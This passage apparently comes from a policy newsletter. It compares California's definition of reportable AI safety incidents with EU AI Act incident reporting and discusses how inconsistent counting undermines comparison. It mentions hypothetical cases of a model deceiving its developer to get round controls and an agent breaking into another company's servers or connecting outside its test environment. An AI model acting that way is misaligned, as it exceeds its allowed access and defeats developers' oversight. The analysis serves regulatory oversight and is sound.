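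The California definition is narrower than its name suggests. It covers a loss of control, or unauthorised access to a model's weights, that causes death or bodily injury. It also covers harm from a "catastrophic risk", which the law defines as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or doing over $1 billion of damage. Finally, it covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. An agent that breaks into another company's servers without hurting or deceiving anyone would probably not qualify. The same break-in could therefore lead to a list of questions from the EU without having to be reported in California.

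The regulators could start work without a common standard because each could ask about the same events under its own law, but comparing the answers is harder. If one company counts every time an agent connects to a computer outside its test environment, it might report 40 incidents, while another that counts only successful break-ins reports four. The first company may well be the more careful one. Unless the Commission sets a definition or inspects the logs itself, the counts will reflect the companies' definitions more than their systems' behavior.

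Uuk also summarises an open letter to EU leaders from three civil society organisations, supported by two members of the European Parliament and several researchers. The organisations point out that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and ask the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations, including companies' evaluation results and use of computing power. With that capacity, the Commission could recount the incidents in both companies' records using one definition.
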